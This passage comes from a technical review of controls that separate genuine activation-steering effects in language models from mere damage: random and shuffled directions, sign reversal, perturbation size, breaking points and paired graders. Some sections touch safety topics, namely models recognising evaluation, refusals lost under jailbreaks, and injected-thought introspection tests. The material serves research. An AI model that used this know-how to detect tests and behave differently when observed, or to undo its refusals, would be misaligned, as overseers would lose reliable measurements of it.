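| Trade-off curve | Comparisons between unequal strengths, and strength that adds only damage | Damage that neither axis measures |
| General specificity | Lost fluency, knowledge or reasoning | Harm to behaviour close to the target |
| Control and robust specificity | Lost refusals on harmful requests, with and without known jailbreaks | New attacks, and poor answers that merely look safe |
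| RAVEL's score | Patches that change every attribute or ruin the answer | Use of a pathway that is normally inactive |
| Target with a penalty for error | Overshooting | A wrong target, or damage to a feature left out |
| Correct result on a task | Gibberish and empty compliance | Harm to abilities the task doesn't use |
| Norm budget | Gains from pushing harder | A damaging direction of the permitted length |
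| Natural range of activations | Activations far from any the model normally produces | A natural activation that is wrong for the prompt |

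## Checks that have exposed damage counted as effect

After choosing an intervention, a researcher can still test whether its effect comes from damage to the model. Most of these tests involve changing one thing about the intervention, such as its direction or sign, and comparing the results.

### Matched controls

The simplest test replaces the steering direction with a random one of the same size, at the same layer and on the same prompts. If merely disturbing the model produces the effect, the random direction should produce it too. The same logic applies to ablating attention heads, where the comparison is with ablating randomly chosen heads.

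*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) ran this test on a direction that switches a model between English and Chinese. Srivastav took the main directions in which activations vary and chose the one that best separated English and Chinese sentences. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in the output of Qwen3.5-2B.

| Prompts | No steering | Language direction | Random direction |
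|---|---|---|---|
| English, steered toward Chinese | almost 0 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese, steered toward English | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |

The control matters more in the second row, because steering toward English counts as successful when Chinese characters disappear, and a broken model might also stop writing them. Here the random push barely changed the share of Chinese characters. But in some larger Qwen models, random pushes also moved the output substantially toward English, so part of the apparent effect there may come from general disturbance of the model.

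A random direction is a fairly weak control. Each activation in this model has 2,048 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02, with any particular direction. If the later layers are sensitive to only a few directions, a random push will mostly miss them. A vector that breaks the model by pushing along one of those directions would easily beat the control.

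The control should also go through the same selection as the result it tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied a direction that separates prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. They correlated how far each prompt's activation extended along this direction with how clearly the model's answer mentioned being tested. They reported the strongest correlation at any layer, and a search over dozens of layers will find some correlation by chance. In Qwen3-32B the peak was 0.188, against 0.134 for the best of ten sets of random directions. In four of the six models, the random directions had the higher peak.

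Shuffling labels preserves more of the original procedure. Yang and colleagues built one set of vectors from the average difference between texts with and without a concept, then built another set after randomly assigning the same texts to the two groups. On English instructions, the vectors from correct labels raised Gemma 2 2B's concept expression by 0.314 points out of 2, while those from random labels raised it by 0.001. Fluency fell by 0.260 with the correct labels and 0.004 with the random ones. These differences may partly reflect vector length, because two random groups have nearly the same average and the vector between them is short unless the researcher rescales it.

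*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by steering logits instead of activations. Its method scores each token by how typical it is of a class of text, such as elementary-level English. At every step, it adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 highest-scoring tokens among the model's 100 most likely. Shuffling the scores among tokens changes which tokens get the boost, but not how many get it or its size. As judged by GPT-4o, shuffling lowered accuracy by 28 to 46 points for reading level and 25 to 36 points for politeness.

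The effect therefore depends on which tokens the method boosts, but the control doesn't measure how much boosting them degrades the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, texts steered for politeness had a perplexity of 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting. For reading level, steering had a lower perplexity than prompting (8.9 against 12.0).

Random and shuffled directions also can't show whether another meaningful direction would have the same effect. Researchers have found that directions for harmless concepts can alter refusals, so a change in refusal alone does not identify a refusal mechanism.

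### Reversing the sign

Another test subtracts the steering vector instead of adding it. If the vector represents a concept, the two pushes should move the behaviour in opposite directions. General damage should be similar either way, because both pushes move the activation equally far. The theory of steering strength supports this, since the rise in cross-entropy from a weak push is proportional to $\alpha^2$, which is the same for $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$.

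A researcher can split the effect $E(\alpha)$ into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't:

$$E_{\text{reversing}} = \frac{E(\alpha) - E(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{shared}} = \frac{E(\alpha) + E(-\alpha)}{2}.$$

Suppose adding a vector lowers accuracy on biology questions by 50 points and subtracting it lowers accuracy by 40. The shared part is 45 points and the reversing part is only 5, which suggests most of the effect is general damage. If subtracting the vector had raised accuracy by 10 points, the reversing part would be 30 and the shared part 20.

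Yang and colleagues got small MMLU gains from weak steering, but some of these vanished or became losses when they reversed the steering's sign. If any slight disturbance were enough to raise accuracy, both signs should have helped. They ran this test on only one model and one benchmark, so it doesn't show that such gains generally depend on direction.

An and colleagues similarly steered toward one class using another class's token scores. When they used the scores for advanced English to produce elementary English, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Random scores had only weakened control, while the wrong class's scores pushed the text in the opposite direction.

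A real effect can fail the test if the behaviour's score starts near one end of its scale. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how clearly a model's output showed awareness of being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering Qwen3-8B toward evaluation raised the average by up to about 1.5. Steering it the other way could lower the average by at most 0.029, its starting value.

An effect that appears with only one sign of a steering vector can still come from damage, because a large vector can do more damage with one sign than the other. Suppose the vector equals the activation. Adding it doubles the activation's length, which the next layer's normalisation largely undoes, but subtracting it leaves a zero vector.

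### Size and breaking point

Steering strengths are hard to compare between layers and methods, because the same multiplier can apply to vectors of very different lengths. Srivastav therefore also reports the relative perturbation

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h' - h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

where $h$ is the activation before steering and $h'$ the activation after it. If $h$ has length 100 and the researcher adds a vector of length 4 at strength 5, the change has length 20 and $\rho$ is 0.2. At a layer where activations have length 25, the same addition gives a $\rho$ of 0.8.

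Matching $\rho$ makes comparisons between directions fairer. At equal perturbation sizes, Srivastav's direction switched Qwen3.5-2B's output to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and to English in 47.5%. Contrastive activation addition did so in 11.2% and 25.2%, so the difference wasn't due to a larger perturbation.

A push with a small $\rho$ can still be unsafe if the later layers are very sensitive to its direction. A small $\rho$ also doesn't show whether the model could have reached the new state by itself. To assess that, researchers need the new state's distance from natural activations and, for learned directions, a comparison with whole-state patching.

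The breaking point is the smallest strength at which the output becomes empty or degenerate. Heidari and colleagues scaled their steering vector to the average length of an activation, so a strength of 0.8 corresponds roughly to a $\rho$ of 0.8. They tried strengths up to 1 in both directions at every layer, looking for responses that were empty, repetitive or not language. Qwen3-32B first produced such responses at 0.8, while Qwen3-8B and two Olmo 3 models produced none in the range tested.

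The figure of 0.8 is probably too high. It comes from a small number of samples, which can easily miss failures that affect only some prompts. The main experiment on Qwen3-32B also produced empty responses at many combinations of layer and strength, although its listed strengths stop at 0.6.

The steering strength that breaks a model also depends on the layer. In all 20 of Srivastav's sweeps through the full depth of various models, strong enough steering caused failures in late layers, typically starting about three quarters of the way through the model. The symptoms varied, so a test for only one would have missed some failures. Strong late steering of Qwen3.5-2B toward English made the text repetitive and concentrated probability on a few tokens, while steering toward Chinese sometimes caused repetition without the same concentration.

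### Whether a model detected an injected thought

Experiments that ask a model whether it detects an injected thought need several controls, because a model that has become more likely to answer "yes" to any question can appear to detect the thought. The original experiment on Claude, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, included control trials with no injection, where any report of an injected thought is a false positive.

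*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Qwen gave no false positives in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. With so few trials, the actual false-positive rates could still be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. In trials with an injection, Qwen reported the injection in up to 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama in up to 31.7%, depending on the layer.

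An injection can itself make a model more likely to say "yes", and a false-positive rate measured without an injection can't reveal this. The researchers therefore added control questions whose answer should be no, as Hahami and colleagues did. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands, which was lower than its rate of reporting an injection at that layer. At many other layers, though, Qwen reported that another model had received an injection as often as it reported one in itself. The researchers attribute those results to a bias toward "yes" that depends on the prompt, and they concentrate on layers where the bias is weaker.

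The detection rates also exclude garbled and off-topic answers. This stops gibberish from counting as either detection or denial, but it can make an effect look more common than it is. If only 10% of answers were coherent and half of those reported an injection, the published rate would be 50%, although the model reported an injection in only 5% of trials. Readers also need the share of coherent answers to tell how often the effect occurred across all trials.

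A model that names the right concept may not be introspecting, because steering toward a concept itself makes the model more likely to mention it. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The paper concludes that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

Some controls do support a specific signal. *Latent Introspection* found that random noise of the same length as the concept vector produced almost no shift toward "yes", so the size of the disturbance can't explain the effect. In several conditions, however, injection shifted answers to confusing questions more than answers about the injection. The study on Qwen and Llama also measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the middle layers on trials where the models denied an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On unrelated questions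 whose answer was plainly no, injection lowered this ratio.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a model with few false positives may still be responding to anything unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection on ordinary control trials but often did on these. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened.

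This doesn't prove that the models lack introspection. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could monitor its own states without knowing what had disturbed them. Telling the two kinds of manipulation apart wouldn't prove introspection either, because a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect many injections without representing anything about the model's own thinking.

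### Reading the outputs

Some failures are obvious from reading the output. At layer 18 and strength 2, Srivastav's steering toward English cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.003, a nearly perfect score. But in a sample answer at that setting, the model denied that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. Without steering, it had correctly said in Chinese that he won. In another sample, a steered Llama model responded to a Spanish sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes by refusing, in English, to discuss child abuse. The unsteered model had also refused, but without mentioning children. A score based only on language would count both steered answers as successes.

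Reading the outputs can also show which of two graders to believe. Heidari and colleagues scored the same outputs on a scale from 0 to 3 and again from 0 to 100. For post-trained Olmo 3 models, about 3% to 6% of outputs scored above zero on the first scale and 57% to 67% on the second. In the reasoning versions, about 95% of the disagreements involved text about a persona or the task that never mentioned evaluation, so most of the additional detections were false alarms.

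A few examples aren't enough to rule out damage. If 5% of outputs are broken, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. Researchers should also read the highest-scoring outputs, since a flaw in the score is most likely to appear there. Short outputs can also hide damage. Srivastav's stopped after 40 tokens, so they couldn't show a collapse that began later.

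### Pairing graders

Reading every output is impractical in large experiments, but two automatic graders can catch much of the damage that reading would reveal if a broken model can't pass both. Srivastav counts an output as a success only if it scores at least 0.8 for the target language and less than 0.5 for repetition. An output that repeats one Chinese word endlessly passes the language test but fails the repetition test.

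Varied nonsense or a fluent falsehood could pass both checks. A language model compared the unsteered answers with 18 outputs that had passed, all from steering Qwen3.5-2B toward English. It rated 72.2% of these outputs as preserving the facts and 11.1% as contradicting them.

The graders need to measure different things. Yang and colleagues tell their concept judge to ignore grammar and coherence, and their fluency judge to ignore relevance. A string of joyful words can therefore get full marks from the concept judge and zero from the fluency judge. By contrast, when An and colleagues added Gemini 3.5 Flash as a second judge of reading level, it gave an accuracy of 85.2%, close to GPT-4o's 84.5%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but because both judges measure reading level, their agreement doesn't rule out damage to anything else.

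A broken model can pass two graders if each only checks that a behavior is absent. Suppose one grader checks that the model doesn't comply with harmful requests, and another checks that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. Gibberish passes both, because it neither helps an attacker nor refuses. The second grader should instead require a useful answer to the harmless request.

Srivastav tried to get Qwen3.5-2B to reason in Chinese on 200 easy science questions. The test shows how a correct answer can serve as the second requirement.

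| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese (%) | Valid final answer (%) | Correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Prompting | 70.5 | 99.0 | 85.5 |
| Moderate steering | 98.0 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| Strong steering | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A researcher who looked only at language would choose strong steering, which never produced a valid answer, and one who looked only at correct answers would choose no steering. Both score zero if an answer has to be correct and contain Chinese reasoning. For prompting and moderate steering, the table doesn't give the share of answers that met both requirements, but it does set limits. If shares $a$ and $b$ of the answers pass two tests, the share that passes both lies between $a + b - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $a$ and $b$. That gives 56.0% to 70.5% for prompting and 78.5% to 80.5% for moderate steering, so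 moderate steering has the higher share wherever the true values lie.
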